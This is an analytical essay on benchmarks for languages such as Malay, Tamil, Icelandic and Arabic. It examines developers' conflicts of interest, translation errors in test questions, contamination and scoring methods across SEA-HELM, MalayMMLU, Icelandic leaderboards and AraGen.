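*SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the tests, has ten authors. Nine work at AI Singapore and also co-wrote *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier generation of the models. The tenth works at Stanford University, whose HELM project inspired the suite.

The first version covered Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Most of its datasets came from other researchers. Susanto and colleagues preferred text originally written in each language, and otherwise used human translations from English. The one exception is a machine-translated dataset that tests whether a model can tell if one Tamil sentence follows logically from another.

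AI Singapore also made four tests itself:

- LINDSEA tests grammar and implied meaning in Indonesian and Tamil. Linguists wrote its questions by hand with native speakers.
- KALAHI asks what a Filipino would do or say in 150 everyday situations, which native speakers helped to write.
- SEA-MTBench is a translated and localised set of two-turn conversations. GPT-4 judges whether each model's replies are better than GPT-3.5's.
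- SEA-IFEval checks whether a model follows exact instructions. The team dropped English instructions that make no sense in the region's scripts, such as those about capital letters in Thai. It also multiplies a model's accuracy by the share of replies in the right language, so a model that follows 80% of instructions but replies in Tamil only half the time scores 40.

Combining the results takes several steps. The team first rescales each score so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100:

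rescaled score = 100 × (score − guessing score)/(100 − guessing score)

On four-option questions, for example, 70% correct becomes a score of 60 after adjusting for guessing. The team then averages the task scores within each ability, the ability scores within each language, and the language scores. Ngui (2025) explains in *SEA-HELM Framework and Leaderboard* that the aim is for every language to count equally.

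As a result, a short test can strongly affect a score. KALAHI was the only test of culture in Filipino, so its 150 prompts made up a seventh of the Filipino score. Ten more correct answers would have raised that score by about a point, even before rescaling. By the same calculation, tests that AI Singapore wrote or localised made up about a third of the regional average. AI Singapore influenced the rest by choosing the datasets, writing the prompts and setting the weights.

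### Where SEA-LION ranks

AI Singapore's models do well on its own leaderboard. A 27-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION v4 ranked fourth of 55 models, and first for Tamil and Filipino, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. Google supplied that version's base model, so Google isn't a neutral source either. When Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) wrote *OpenSeal*, AI Singapore had not published a technical report on v4, so readers had no full account of its training.

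The next generation did come with a report. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (September 2026) presented two models adapted from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and tested on an updated SEA-HELM, which added Malay and Burmese. The table gives the scores for each model and for the Nvidia model it started from.

| Language | Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B | SEA-LION v4.8, 30B | Nemotron 3 Super, 120B | SEA-LION v4.8, 120B |
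|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.23 | 10.61 | 4.98 | 31.35 |
| Filipino | 55.53 | 61.82 | 66.92 | 71.01 |
| Indonesian | 65.36 | 65.87 | 70.78 | 73.10 |
| Malay | 58.00 | 62.09 | 68.66 | 73.25 |
| Tamil | 22.50 | 33.14 | 21.83 | 56.35 |
| Thai | 62.90 | 62.60 | 56.61 | 68.66 |
| Vietnamese | 60.72 | 64.86 | 55.31 | 70.36 |
| Average | 46.89 | 51.57 | 49.30 | 63.44 |

The larger model gained 14 points on average, and Burmese and Tamil account for about 62% of that gain. Some of it may have little to do with language. Nemotron 3 Super scored 60.85 for conversation in Tamil but only 2.75 for reasoning and 17.89 for understanding. It also scored lower in Thai and Vietnamese than the Nvidia model a quarter of its size.

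Both results would make sense if the larger Nvidia model often gave its answers in the wrong format. In the original SEA-HELM, a model had to put a set word before its answer, such as *Jawaban* ("answer") in Indonesian, and the scoring program treated a reply without it as blank. If the updated version kept this rule, SEA-LION may partly have learned to answer in the expected format, which is useful but different from understanding Tamil. AI Singapore could settle this by publishing how many of each model's replies the program failed to read.

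The smaller model's gain depends on which Nvidia model is used as the baseline. The abstract reports an improvement from 46.06 to 51.57, but 46.06 is the score of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a newer Nvidia model that AI Singapore merged into its own at the end of training. Measured from Nemotron 3 Nano, where training began, the gain is 4.7 points instead of 5.5. The paper also reports improvements in all seven languages, although the Thai score is slightly lower than Nano's. It describes the model's Malay knowledge score as "competitive", but that score is 53.28, compared with 61.58 and 71.22 for the two Nvidia models.

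Part of the gain comes from a larger model rather than from regional text. During the final training, a 550-billion-parameter Nvidia model scored SEA-LION's answers token by token, and SEA-LION learned to imitate its choices. AI Singapore disclosed this but did not report the larger model's own SEA-HELM score. Its report compares SEA-LION only with Nvidia's smaller models, so readers have to go to the leaderboard for Qwen's and Gemma's scores.

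### What outsiders have checked

SEA-LION's weights are public. AI Singapore provides the code for running the tests in its *SEA-HELM* repository, and its *SEA-LION v4* page links to public collections of evaluation and training data. Outsiders could therefore repeat most of the evaluation, but none appears to have published a full rerun.

The nearest thing to an independent check is *MERaLiON-TextLLM* (2025), a paper from a rival Singaporean developer. It reports scores for SEA-LION v3 on a different test, a set of exam questions in English, Chinese, Indonesian and Malay. SEA-LION v3 and its base model, Gemma 2 9B, both averaged 79.0%. SEA-LION was 1.3 points ahead in Indonesian and 1.4 behind in Malay. All the scores in the table are consistent with a test of 150 questions per language, in which case each of those gaps would be two questions. An older SEA-LION beat its base model, Llama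 3 8B, by 4.6 points. The test covers exam knowledge and only two of the region's languages, so it doesn't contradict SEA-HELM, but it doesn't support the idea that v3 was generally better than Gemma.

Test data may also have leaked into the models' training data. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite earlier studies that flagged four tests from the original SEA-HELM (FLORES, XCOPA, XNLI and XQuAD) as contaminated in the two base models of SEA-LION v3. An inherited leak would raise the base model's score too, so it can't easily explain a gain over the base, though it could help both models against rivals. A leak during AI Singapore's own training would be worse because it could explain such a gain. The v4.8 training data included many sentences paired with their English translations, and copies of a translation test would be most likely to appear there. The technical report doesn't describe any search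 for them.

### Who wrote MalayMMLU

*MalayMMLU* (Poh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 24,213 multiple-choice questions in Malay. Six of its eight authors listed YTL AI Labs as an affiliation, and four of those six also listed Universiti Malaya. One of the six, Foong Chee Mun, is the company's chief executive. The corresponding author, Chan Chee Seng, led the university team that worked with YTL on the ILMU model. In an interview in w.media's *ILMU* (2025), Chan traces the model to an early 2023 project by three students, all of whom are also among the benchmark's authors.

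The questions come from an official online learning platform where Malaysian teachers upload practice exams. Poh and colleagues removed questions that had pictures or sound, lacked answers, or used non-Latin scripts, including Jawi, the Arabic-based script for Malay. They also removed near-duplicates, defined as questions more than 85% alike. People with university-level Malay then checked a random sample, and a professional linguist verified their work.

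The result covers 22 school subjects, with at least 96 questions in each. Only 26% of the questions are about the Malay language itself. The others are written in Malay but test subjects such as history, Islam, accounting and biology. Guessing scores 38%, because many questions have only two or three options.

MalayMMLU's dataset and evaluation code are public. The account that hosts the dataset carries both institutions' names and also hosts UMxYTL AI Labs' *MalayMMLU Poster*. Researchers with no model to promote in Malaysia have also used the benchmark. *Transport and Merge* (2026), for example, uses it to measure the effect of merging models.

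### The claim for ILMU

YTL claimed first place twice, first in December 2024, a month after MalayMMLU's publication, when it announced that ILMU 0.1 outperformed all other models in Malay. The Star's *YTL Power unveils Ilmu 0.1, Malaysia’s first LLM* (2024), citing a company statement, called MalayMMLU "the internationally recognised standard" for the language.

Malaysia's prime minister launched the full model at a regional summit in August 2025. YTL Power's *YTL AI Labs Launches ILMU* (2025) reports the highest MalayMMLU score "among all frontier models" and quotes Foong's claim that "we are the best-performing LLM in the world" for Malay. The announcement gives no figures and does not mention that Foong's company co-wrote the test. YTL had disclosed this earlier in YTL Power's *YTL AI Labs Releases the First MalayMMLU*, which announced the test as a joint project with the university,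 but someone who read only the launch announcement would have taken MalayMMLU for an outside standard.

YTL appears to have run the comparison itself, since neither the announcement nor Chan's interview mentions an outside evaluator. Seasia's *Malaysia unveils ILMU, Its 1st homegrown multimodal AI* gives 86.98% for ILMU and 84.98% for GPT-4o. Chan later gave 87.2% for ILMU, which may come from a newer version or another run. The GPT-4o figure matches the one in the 2024 paper, so YTL probably reused that result instead of testing the current GPT-4o.

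The 2-point lead amounts to about 484 questions, and the standard error of the difference is only 0.3 points, so the lead is too large to be chance, but differences in marking could explain it. In the 2024 paper, the team marked models with public weights by the probabilities they assigned to each option, which always produces an answer. For commercial models such as GPT-4o, the team searched the written reply for the right text. If that search missed a correct answer in one reply out of 50, GPT-4o lost 2 points. YTL has ILMU's weights, so it could have used either method, and the announcement doesn't say which.

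According to RinggitPlus' *YTL Power Launches ILMU, Malaysia’s First Homegrown Large Language Model*, ILMU also beat DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5 on MalayMMLU, days after OpenAI released GPT-5. The article incorrectly states that the benchmark includes dialects such as Kelantanese. Poh and colleagues list the absence of Kelantan Malay among the benchmark's limitations. ILMU may well understand the dialect, but its MalayMMLU score isn't evidence that it does.

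As of early December 2026, no outsider appears to have published a replication of ILMU's score. YTL keeps the weights private, so outsiders cannot use Nex-AGI's method for testing Rio's model to check Chan's statement that the team trained ILMU from scratch. Meanwhile, ILMU is reaching more people. In September 2026, *100,000 anak muda berpeluang akses ILMUchat Pro percuma* (Alif, 2026) reported a plan to give 100,000 young Malaysians three months of free access to ILMU's paid chatbot. In November, *YTL’s Cikgu ILMU helps parents break down schoolwork, says executive director* (Busst, 2026) described a free tool that explains the school curriculum. A test made of school questions is a sensible choice for that use, regardless of who wrote it.

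### How writing the test can tilt the result

A developer that writes a careful test in good faith can still produce one that favors its own model.

The choice of topics can decide which model ranks first. In the 2024 results, Sailor 14B, a model trained on Southeast Asian text, scored 72.3% and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 72.5%. Sailor led by 2.6 points on questions about the Malay language, while Gemma led by 5.4 points on science and mathematics. A team could reasonably treat a Malay benchmark as mainly a test of Malay, which would put Sailor first, or as a general exam, which would put Gemma first. The choice of languages may matter too. The seven languages in the updated SEA-HELM are those for which AI Singapore prepared instruction data, and they do not include Khmer or Lao.

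As with CHOCLO, the test and the training text may also come from similar sources. Chan lists "curriculum-aligned content" for primary and secondary schools among ILMU's training data, and MalayMMLU's questions follow the same curriculum. GPT-4o's developers didn't know their model would be tested on MalayMMLU. MalayMMLU's developers may still have the near-duplicates they removed from the test, though there is no evidence that YTL trained ILMU on them.

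Prompt wording can also favor the developer's own model. A team that writes a test has to try it on some model, and its own is usually the easiest to use. The team rewords any instruction that its model misreads, but it may never notice when a rival's model misreads one, or may take the low score at face value. SEA-HELM's required answer word could have this effect, because AI Singapore knows about it while training its models and Nvidia probably does not.

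Repeated testing can raise a model's score through luck and by helping the developer learn which training text works best. A long test limits only the luck. On MalayMMLU, publishing the best of ten equally good versions would add only about 0.3 points, far less than ILMU's lead. But if the developer finds that school textbooks raise the score and newspapers don't, it can train the next version on more textbooks. That version would also do better on new questions from the same platform, though Malaysians who use it for other things may see little improvement.

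Finally, a developer chooses which rival models to compare against and when to publish. It can wait until its new model is ahead, then compare it with scores that are a year old. GPT-4o had been available for about 15 months when YTL launched ILMU.

### The case for home-made tests

Without these developers, there might have been no serious test. Poh and colleagues put Malay at about 0.1% of web content and count fewer than 100 Malay questions in SeaBench, one of the few earlier tests to include the language. SEA-HELM needed paid native speakers in five languages and linguists who could write grammar questions in Tamil. An American or Chinese laboratory could easily afford that but has little reason to do it, while a national project needs such tests to find out whether its training is working.

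The developers have also published results unfavorable to themselves or their region. In the 2024 paper, GPT-4o came first and the Malaysian model MaLLaM scored 42%, barely better than guessing. Two of AI Singapore's own SEA-LION v3 models scored about 15 and 18 out of 100 on its Burmese benchmark, described in *BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026). Readers can see the oddities in Nvidia's Tamil scores only because AI Singapore published full tables for v4.8.

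AI Singapore has also improved its methods. The first SEA-HELM results came from single runs without error bars. The updated version averages eight runs per model and calculates 95% confidence intervals, although the main tables for v4.8 omit the intervals. Averaging more runs reduces random error, but not bias from the choice of topics or prompts. The table lists a safeguard for each source of bias.

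| Source of bias | Safeguard | SEA-LION on SEA-HELM | ILMU on MalayMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of topics | Separate scores for each topic, which readers can reweight | Published | Missing from the launch announcement |
| Familiar sources | Questions from outside writers, and a search of the training data | Many outside datasets, but no search reported | Questions by teachers, but no search reported |
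| Prompts tuned on the developer's model | Public prompts, and reruns with different ones | Prompts public | Prompt public, but ILMU's settings not announced |
| Repeated testing | Hidden or newly written questions | New tasks in 2026, some written by AI Singapore | None announced |
| Choice of rivals and date | An outsider who picks the rivals and tests them all at once | A broad leaderboard, but AI Singapore runs it | None |

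Some safeguards conflict. Outsiders can look for bad questions and rerun the test if the questions are public, but a hidden test set requires everyone to trust whoever keeps it. If the keeper also builds models, a developer still controls the test used to judge its own models.

The most useful check on ILMU would be for a university to test it and its current rivals with the same prompt and the same marking. This would be cheap, because YTL sells access to the model and the 24,213 questions total only about 3 million characters. It would not recreate the August 2025 result unless YTL still offers the version it tested then. YTL could let anyone re-mark that test by publishing ILMU's original answers to every question.

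## Iceland: errors in the test questions

An outside rerun of ILMU on MalayMMLU would check YTL's score, but not the test questions. In March 2026, five researchers, most of them based in Iceland, published *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir et al., 2026), for which they read samples of questions from twelve Icelandic tests. In the sample from one machine-translated test, they found no valid questions.

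### The two leaderboards

Icelandic has two public leaderboards for language models. Miðeind, an Icelandic language-technology company, runs one, and EuroEval, a project that covered 18 European languages in October 2025, runs the other. By that month, Miðeind had run 59 models on six tests. Its *Icelandic LLM leaderboard* lists each model's six scores and their unweighted average.

Miðeind and EuroEval both use Icelandic versions of Belebele, a reading test with 900 questions, and WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which the model picks one of two words to fill a gap in a sentence. Both also use ARC, each in its own machine translation, and a set of about 2,000 questions on Icelandic culture and history. GPT-4o wrote the culture and history questions from Wikipedia articles, and people then checked and corrected them. Miðeind adds two grammar tests. EuroEval's longer list includes machine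 translations of MMLU and HellaSwag, and a reading test called MultiWikiQA, which Google's Gemini wrote from Wikipedia and nobody corrected.

EuroEval marks some tests "unofficial", which apparently means their results don't appear on its public leaderboard. The Icelandic versions of HellaSwag, MMLU, ARC, Belebele and MultiWikiQA are all unofficial, so their errors did not affect EuroEval's public ranking. Anyone can still run them with EuroEval's software and publish the scores. Miðeind doesn't use MMLU or HellaSwag, but its ARC translation makes up a sixth of each model's average.

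### How the researchers judged the questions

Ingimundarson and colleagues drew a random tenth of each test, up to 250 items per test, for a total of 1,736 items. Three of them, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, gave every item one of three labels. They used "OK" for valid items and "flawed" for items with errors of spelling, grammar or vocabulary. The lowest label covered wrong answers, other severe flaws and obviously poor machine translation.

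They measured how well the three annotators agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the labels run from good to bad, a disagreement between the top and bottom labels counts more than a disagreement between neighbouring labels. The table shows the results for eight of the tests.

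| Test | Origin | Counts in which ranking | Items sampled | Alpha | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Machine translation | Neither | 250 | 0.22 | None valid |
| MMLU | Machine translation | Neither | 28 | 0.31 | Under 10% valid |
| ARC, EuroEval's version | Machine translation | Neither | 112 | 0.39 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| ARC, Miðeind's version | Machine translation | Miðeind's | 112 | 0.61 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
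| MultiWikiQA | Gemini, uncorrected | Neither | 250 | 0.71 | Under half valid |
| Icelandic culture questions | GPT-4o, with human corrections | Miðeind's, and EuroEval's in altered form | 200 | 0.54 | Much better than MultiWikiQA, with some errors |
| Belebele | Human translation, according to its developers | Miðeind's | 90 | 0.49 | Surprisingly few valid |
| WinoGrande | Human translation | Both | 109 | 0.54 | None severely flawed |

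Ingimundarson and colleagues call the agreement on HellaSwag, MMLU and EuroEval's ARC "questionable", using a lenient scale from a study of psychiatric diagnoses. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure of agreement, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from values below 0.667, and nine of the twelve tests are below that.

However, alpha can also be low because a test is uniformly bad. If annotators disagree in 10% of comparisons and would disagree in 50% by chance, alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.8. If nearly all the items deserve the same label, chance disagreement might be only 12.5%, and the same 10% gives an alpha of 0.2. On HellaSwag, none of the three annotators called any item valid, and they disagreed only about how bad each one was. Since a random sample of 250 items contained no valid ones, probably no more than about 1.2% of the whole test is valid.

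The MMLU result is much weaker. The 28 items came from a portion of the test with only 277 questions, while the English original has about 14,000. The confidence interval for alpha runs from 0.01 to 0.62. For one of the grammar tests, the sample was 20 items, and even finding no errors in them would still be compatible with errors in 14% of the test.

The annotators also knew which tests were machine-made, and Ingimundarson and colleagues accept that this may have biased them. The researchers could have mixed the items from all the tests and hidden their origin, though clumsy translation would often have revealed it. They left out two tests that some of them had helped to create.

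### From wrong names to wrong grammar

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced both translations of ARC. The gap between 20% and 55% valid questions is too large to be chance in samples of 112, so it probably comes from how each team instructed the model or prepared the text. In a 2024 translation competition, human judges scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81.9 out of 100 for English to Icelandic and human translators 93.1.

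Miðeind's version apparently replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones. This is sensible for fictional schoolchildren, but a question about the process Louis Pasteur created to reduce bacteria in milk ended up calling him "Louis Guðmundsson". EuroEval's version of a question about which protist (a kind of single-celled organism) is a "bi-flagellate autotroph" left those two words in English and translated "protist" as the Icelandic word for "antibody". Another question consisted of the word *gös* ("gases") 399 times, although EuroEval's filter for repetitive items may have caught it.

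Machine-written questions can be fluent and still make no sense. One MultiWikiQA item pairs an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal with a question about the parents of Sigurjón Nordal, whom the article never mentions. The expected answer is Salvör's parents. Crowd workers had earlier rated the fluency of 150 Icelandic items in this test at about 2.68 out of 3, but they did not judge whether the questions had correct answers. The corrected GPT-4o questions did much better, which suggests that human checking helps, although they also came from a different model.

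Tests made from genuine Icelandic text had different errors. ScaLA, which counts in EuroEval's ranking, takes sentences from sources such as parliamentary speeches and alters some by deleting a word or swapping two. The model must then judge which sentences are grammatical. ScaLA's developers checked this method only on a sample of Danish. Some of the Icelandic sentences are still correct after a word is deleted, but are labelled ungrammatical. Others are labelled grammatical although a stenographer's note, such as "Speaker rings", interrupts them. Another EuroEval grammar test treats every sentence that a proofreader corrected as ungrammatical. A sample of 250 contained 39 corrections of style, which have little to do with grammar.

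### Turkey the country and turkey the bird

One item in the Icelandic Belebele uses the wrong word for its correct answer, Turkey. All the answer options are countries or other political territories, but the test has *kalkúnn*, which means the bird, instead of *Tyrkland*, the Icelandic name for the country.

The answer key still marks that option as correct, although none of the options is right when read as Icelandic. A model that correctly interprets both the passage and the options loses the point if it picks one of the real countries. A model that in effect translates the options back into English gets "turkey" and scores the point. A weaker grasp of Icelandic can therefore be an advantage on a question meant to test reading in Icelandic.

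Belebele's developers say fluent experts translated it without machine translation. Ingimundarson and colleagues think some of the Icelandic translators used machine translation anyway, since nobody fluent in both languages would make this mistake. Paid human translations evidently still need to be checked. Bijl de Vroe, Stampoulidis and colleagues (2025) hired a leading Nordic translation company to translate ARC into Finnish for *Comparing Human and Machine Translations of Generative Language Model Evaluation Datasets*. A native speaker judged much of the first delivery poor, and the company had to revise the whole set.

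### What wrong answers do to a ranking

Ingimundarson and colleagues ask whether a test with 80% valid and 20% severely flawed questions would be acceptable if it still separated good models from bad ones. They did not measure how the errors affect rankings, but the question can be partly answered with arithmetic.

Suppose a test has four options per question, and 20% of the answer keys point at random to a wrong option. A model that truly knows a fraction p of the answers scores p on the sound questions. On the others it earns a point only by making the same mistake as the key, which happens in a third of the cases where it is wrong. Its expected score is

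score = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)/3

| True accuracy | Expected score with 20% wrong keys |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 72.7% |
| 80% | 65.3% |

The order of the models stays the same, but the highest honest score falls to 80%, and a 10-point gap shrinks to 7.3 points. By the formula for separate samples, an evaluator who needed about 200 questions to reliably detect the original gap would need about 620 to detect the smaller one.

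A score well above 80% on this test would be suspicious, because a model could hardly reach it without learning the wrong answers in the key. Agreement with wrong keys can therefore indicate contamination. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for models that agreed with wrong keys unusually often. The method draws on a branch of educational statistics that models how test-takers of different ability respond to each question. It also identifies faulty questions. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had a wrong or debatable answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Icelandic evaluators could use a similar method to decide which questions a native speaker should read first.

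Translation errors are systematic, so they can change how models rank. Suppose that 20% of the questions are faulty, and that the expected answers to these tend to match a reading of the Icelandic as word-for-word English. Model A answers 90% of the sound questions correctly and model B 80%. B learned from a lot of translated text and gives the expected answer to 70% of the faulty questions, while A does so for only 20%. A's total is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76 and B's is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78, so B ranks first even though it does worse on the sound questions.

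With 20% of questions faulty, model B overtakes model A when B's lead on the faulty questions is more than four times A's lead on the sound ones. If A leads by 10 points on the sound questions, B must lead by more than 40 on the faulty ones, which is a lot. If A leads by 2 points, B needs a lead of just over 8. On Miðeind's leaderboard in June 2025, the second and third models averaged 80.31 and 80.21. Leaving out the machine-translated ARC reverses their order, with averages of 77.7 and 78.0. Differences this small mean little, but leaderboards still rank models by them.

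Many flawed questions, however, barely lower the score. The leading model scored 93.9% on Miðeind's ARC, although only about 55% of the questions were valid. For every 100 questions, it must therefore have given the expected answer to at least about 39 of the 45 flawed ones. Misspelled or stilted Icelandic evidently doesn't stop a strong model from answering school science questions, so the test may measure science knowledge reasonably well but Icelandic poorly.

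### Evidence from other tests

Studies that corrected or removed faulty items suggest that such items affect scores more than rankings. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined image-recognition tests and found that accepting correct labels alongside the original ones raised the score of the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%. In one comparison of rankings before and after correction, about one pair of models in twenty switched order (Kendall's tau of 0.90).

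In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to check twelve English tests against 19 rules that teachers follow when writing multiple-choice questions. Removing questions that broke the rules changed the ranking of models more than chance would explain. Every HellaSwag question they checked broke at least two rules, so translation may not have caused all the faults in the Icelandic version.

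The Finnish experiment is the most direct test of a bias towards translated text. Bijl de Vroe and colleagues tested seven Finnish models on human and machine translations of the same 1,172 ARC questions. Larger models beat smaller ones on both. But the original Poro 34B scored higher than its chat-tuned version on the human translation (41.4% to 39.7%) and lower on the machine translation (36.9% to 39.1%). Poro's developers had machine-translated the Finnish part of the chat-tuning data from English, so the chat version had been trained on text much like the machine-translated test.

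That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Treating two models' results as separate samples gives a standard error of about 2 points for the difference between them, so neither gap is clearly more than chance. A second pair of models also switched places, but only by a few tenths of a point.

In one question about chameleons, the human translator used the Finnish verb for a predator's hunting, while the machine used the more common verb, which describes hunting by humans. Poro's chat version chose the right answer only when given the machine translation, even though its verb was wrong. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) found a similar tendency in Swedish, where the models it covered mostly preferred machine-translated sentences to human ones.

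A machine-translated test could therefore favor a national developer that fills gaps in its data with translations over one that trains on carefully chosen native text. Nobody has yet measured this for Icelandic.

### Why people still translate tests

Translating a test takes less work and money than writing one, and using the same questions allows comparison between languages. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) audited machine translations of the five English tests also used in the Hungarian re-evaluation. The translations covered 20 European languages, but not Icelandic. On an automatic measure of translation quality from 0 to 1, ARC's median score ranged from 0.97 to 0.98 across the languages, and HellaSwag's from only 0.42 to 0.65. HellaSwag's answers are often sentence fragments, which the translation software handled badly. For 327 of its 10,042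 questions, at least one language had an empty answer option. The team repaired the structural faults it found in the files and released the corrected versions.

So HellaSwag translates badly even into large languages, and discarding the Icelandic version, as Ingimundarson and colleagues propose, would lose little. There is a stronger case for keeping a translated exam such as MMLU. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models on machine-translated MMLU and on tests written in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was as high as 0.89 for tests close to a school curriculum, which means they disagreed on about one pair of models in 18. It fell to 0.51 for facts about Sweden, or disagreement on about one pair in four.

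Strong models tend to do well on everything, so agreement between translated and native scores proves little on its own. The team therefore tested whether the translated score still helped to predict the native one after allowing for model size and general command of the language. It clearly helped in four of seven comparisons, the evidence was doubtful in two, and it did not help significantly for the Swedish facts. The Swedish test was the only one with free-text answers, which may partly explain the result. A developer could reasonably use translated MMLU to estimate a model's knowledge of physics or medicine, but not to support a claim about its knowledge of the country it was built for.

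Even a good translation can give away the answer to a WinoGrande question, because in many languages an adjective after the gap has to match the gender of the missing noun. For *The Icelandic WinoGrande dataset v. 1.0*, people reviewed 1,767 English items, adapted the 1,095 that could work in Icelandic and dropped the rest.

### Recommendations and replies

Ingimundarson and colleagues advise against machine-translated tests where translation into the language is not yet good enough, or where nobody has checked and corrected at least a sample. They say the same of questions written by language models. They want native speakers involved from the start and suggest that Icelandic evaluators draw on material from Icelandic schools. They also ask for more varied tests, since several existing ones measure nearly the same thing and few require a model to write Icelandic.

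They answer the question about the 80% test by saying that flawed questions do harm even when the ranking doesn't change, because developers use tests to steer training. A developer that keeps whichever version of a model scores highest on bad Icelandic may be training its models to use it.

Checking a sample is feasible. The three annotators made 5,208 judgements, which would take about 87 hours at a minute each. Finding and correcting every error in the full tests would take far longer. Some new tests follow the approach they recommend. *Icelandic Math Eval* uses 1,027 problems from Icelandic mathematics competitions, on which models scored between 81% and 93%. For larger languages, *Building a European Multilingual Evaluation Dataset* (2026) describes how the European Commission's translation service and master's students in translation adapted MMLU into 11 languages.

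As of early December 2026, neither Miðeind nor EuroEval appears to have responded publicly or corrected the tests in reply. The closest to a reply is *Gold vs. Translation*, co-written by EuroEval's creator, Dan Saattrup Nielsen, but it does not cover Icelandic.

EuroEval had already been downgrading weak tests before the study came out. According to its 2025 release notes, collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of euroeval*, it replaced MMLU with questions from *Life in the UK* as its official English-language knowledge test. It also added MultiWikiQA as an unofficial test in every language except Portuguese, where it made the test official because it had no other reading test.

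## Arabic and Persian: leaderboards with hidden questions

The researchers who audited the Icelandic tests could find errors because the questions are public, but developers can also train their models on public questions. Of the four Arabic leaderboards below, two publish all their questions and two hide them, at least for a time.

| Leaderboard | Run by | Models from the same organisations | Hidden questions | Main scoring method | Latest known status |
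|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard | 2A2I, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and Hugging Face | Falcon-Arabic (TII) | None | Likelihood of each answer option | Version 1 closed, version 2 running in 2025 |
| AraGen | Inception and MBZUAI | Jais (Inception), K2-Think (MBZUAI) | 279 at launch, then 340 | Model judge, six criteria | Third set in use, date unknown |
| BALSAM | King Salman Global Academy for Arabic Language, with partners | Fanar and ALLaM, from partner institutes | 37,419 | Model judge, 0 to 3 points | Results published in November 2025 |
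| QIMMA | TII | Falcon-Arabic | None | Likelihood for multiple choice, automatic measures for text and code | Live in April 2026 |

### The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard

Some early Arabic leaderboards asked developers to run the test themselves and upload their scores, which nobody verified. In May 2024, a group called 2A2I, Abu Dhabi's TII and Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, launched a leaderboard that ran the models centrally. It received about 700 models from more than 180 organisations in under seven months, according to Hugging Face's *The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard 2* (2025).

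Central testing removed one source of doubt, but the tests themselves were weak. Many were translations from English, and models had reached near-perfect scores on some. A fault in the marking of one test, AlGhafa, also cost some weaker models up to 20 points and barely affected strong ones. In February 2025 the organisers replaced the machine translations with tests written in Arabic or translated by people. The largest addition was ArabicMMLU, with almost 15,000 questions from school exams. Version 1 then stopped taking models, as the organisers told the user StarscreamDeceptions, in *It seems this Leaderboard has been abandoned?*

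TII's *Introducing the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard* describes the leaderboard's main scoring method, which is likelihood scoring. In Hungary, Qwen3-4B's lead over Racka did not show under the same method because Qwen3-4B had no chance to reason.

TII pays for the computing and also builds one of the competing models, Falcon-Arabic. *New Arabic language model outperforms larger competitors* reports that Falcon-Arabic beat similar-sized Arabic models on ArabicMMLU, EXAMS, MadinahQA and AraTrust, all part of version 2. Other organisations wrote those four tests, so the conflict of interest is milder than in Southeast Asia. But TII's developers knew which tests would count and could read every question, because all the questions in both versions are public.

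### AraGen: questions with an expiry date

TahawulTech's *Inception and MBZUAI launch AraGen Leaderboard for Arabic LLM ecosystem* identifies Inception as part of the G42 group, which also helped launch K2-Think. Hugging Face's *Rethinking LLM Evaluation with 3C3H* (2024) describes AraGen's plan to keep a set of questions hidden for three months, then publish it with the marking code and start a new set.

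The models write free-text answers, and a model judge compares each with a reference answer. It gives 0 or 1 for correctness (c) and for completeness (p), and 1 to 5 for conciseness, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (s₁ to s₄). The score for one answer is

score = c × [1 + p + (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ − 4)/4] / 6

A correct, complete answer rated 3 for conciseness and 5 on the remaining criteria scores (1 + 1 + 3.5)/6, or 92%. A wrong answer scores zero, however polite or concise it is.

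The organisers tested several judges before choosing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini agreed best with a human marker, but its kappa was only 0.46, on the same scale as the Icelandic study's alpha. Claude's kappa was close to that, and its marks were much more consistent from run to run. GPT-4o mini also marked its own answers higher (0.71) than Claude (0.63) or Llama (0.64) did, whereas Claude's mark for its own answers was within the range of the other judges' marks.

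### A 20-point drop that isn't a leak

In March 2025 Inception published the first 279 questions and replaced them with 340 new ones. Inception's *Arabic Leaderboards* gives ten models' scores on both sets.

| Model | First set (%) | Second set (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 82.67 | 70.25 | 12.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.74 | 55.60 | 23.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.71 | 56.54 | 21.2 |
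| GPT-4o | 73.89 | 57.38 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek | 71.28 | 51.00 | 20.3 |
| o3-mini | 70.91 | 51.63 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66.40 | 44.79 | 21.6 |
| o1-mini | 64.95 | 43.78 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.40 | 40.62 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.58 | 43.09 | 19.5 |

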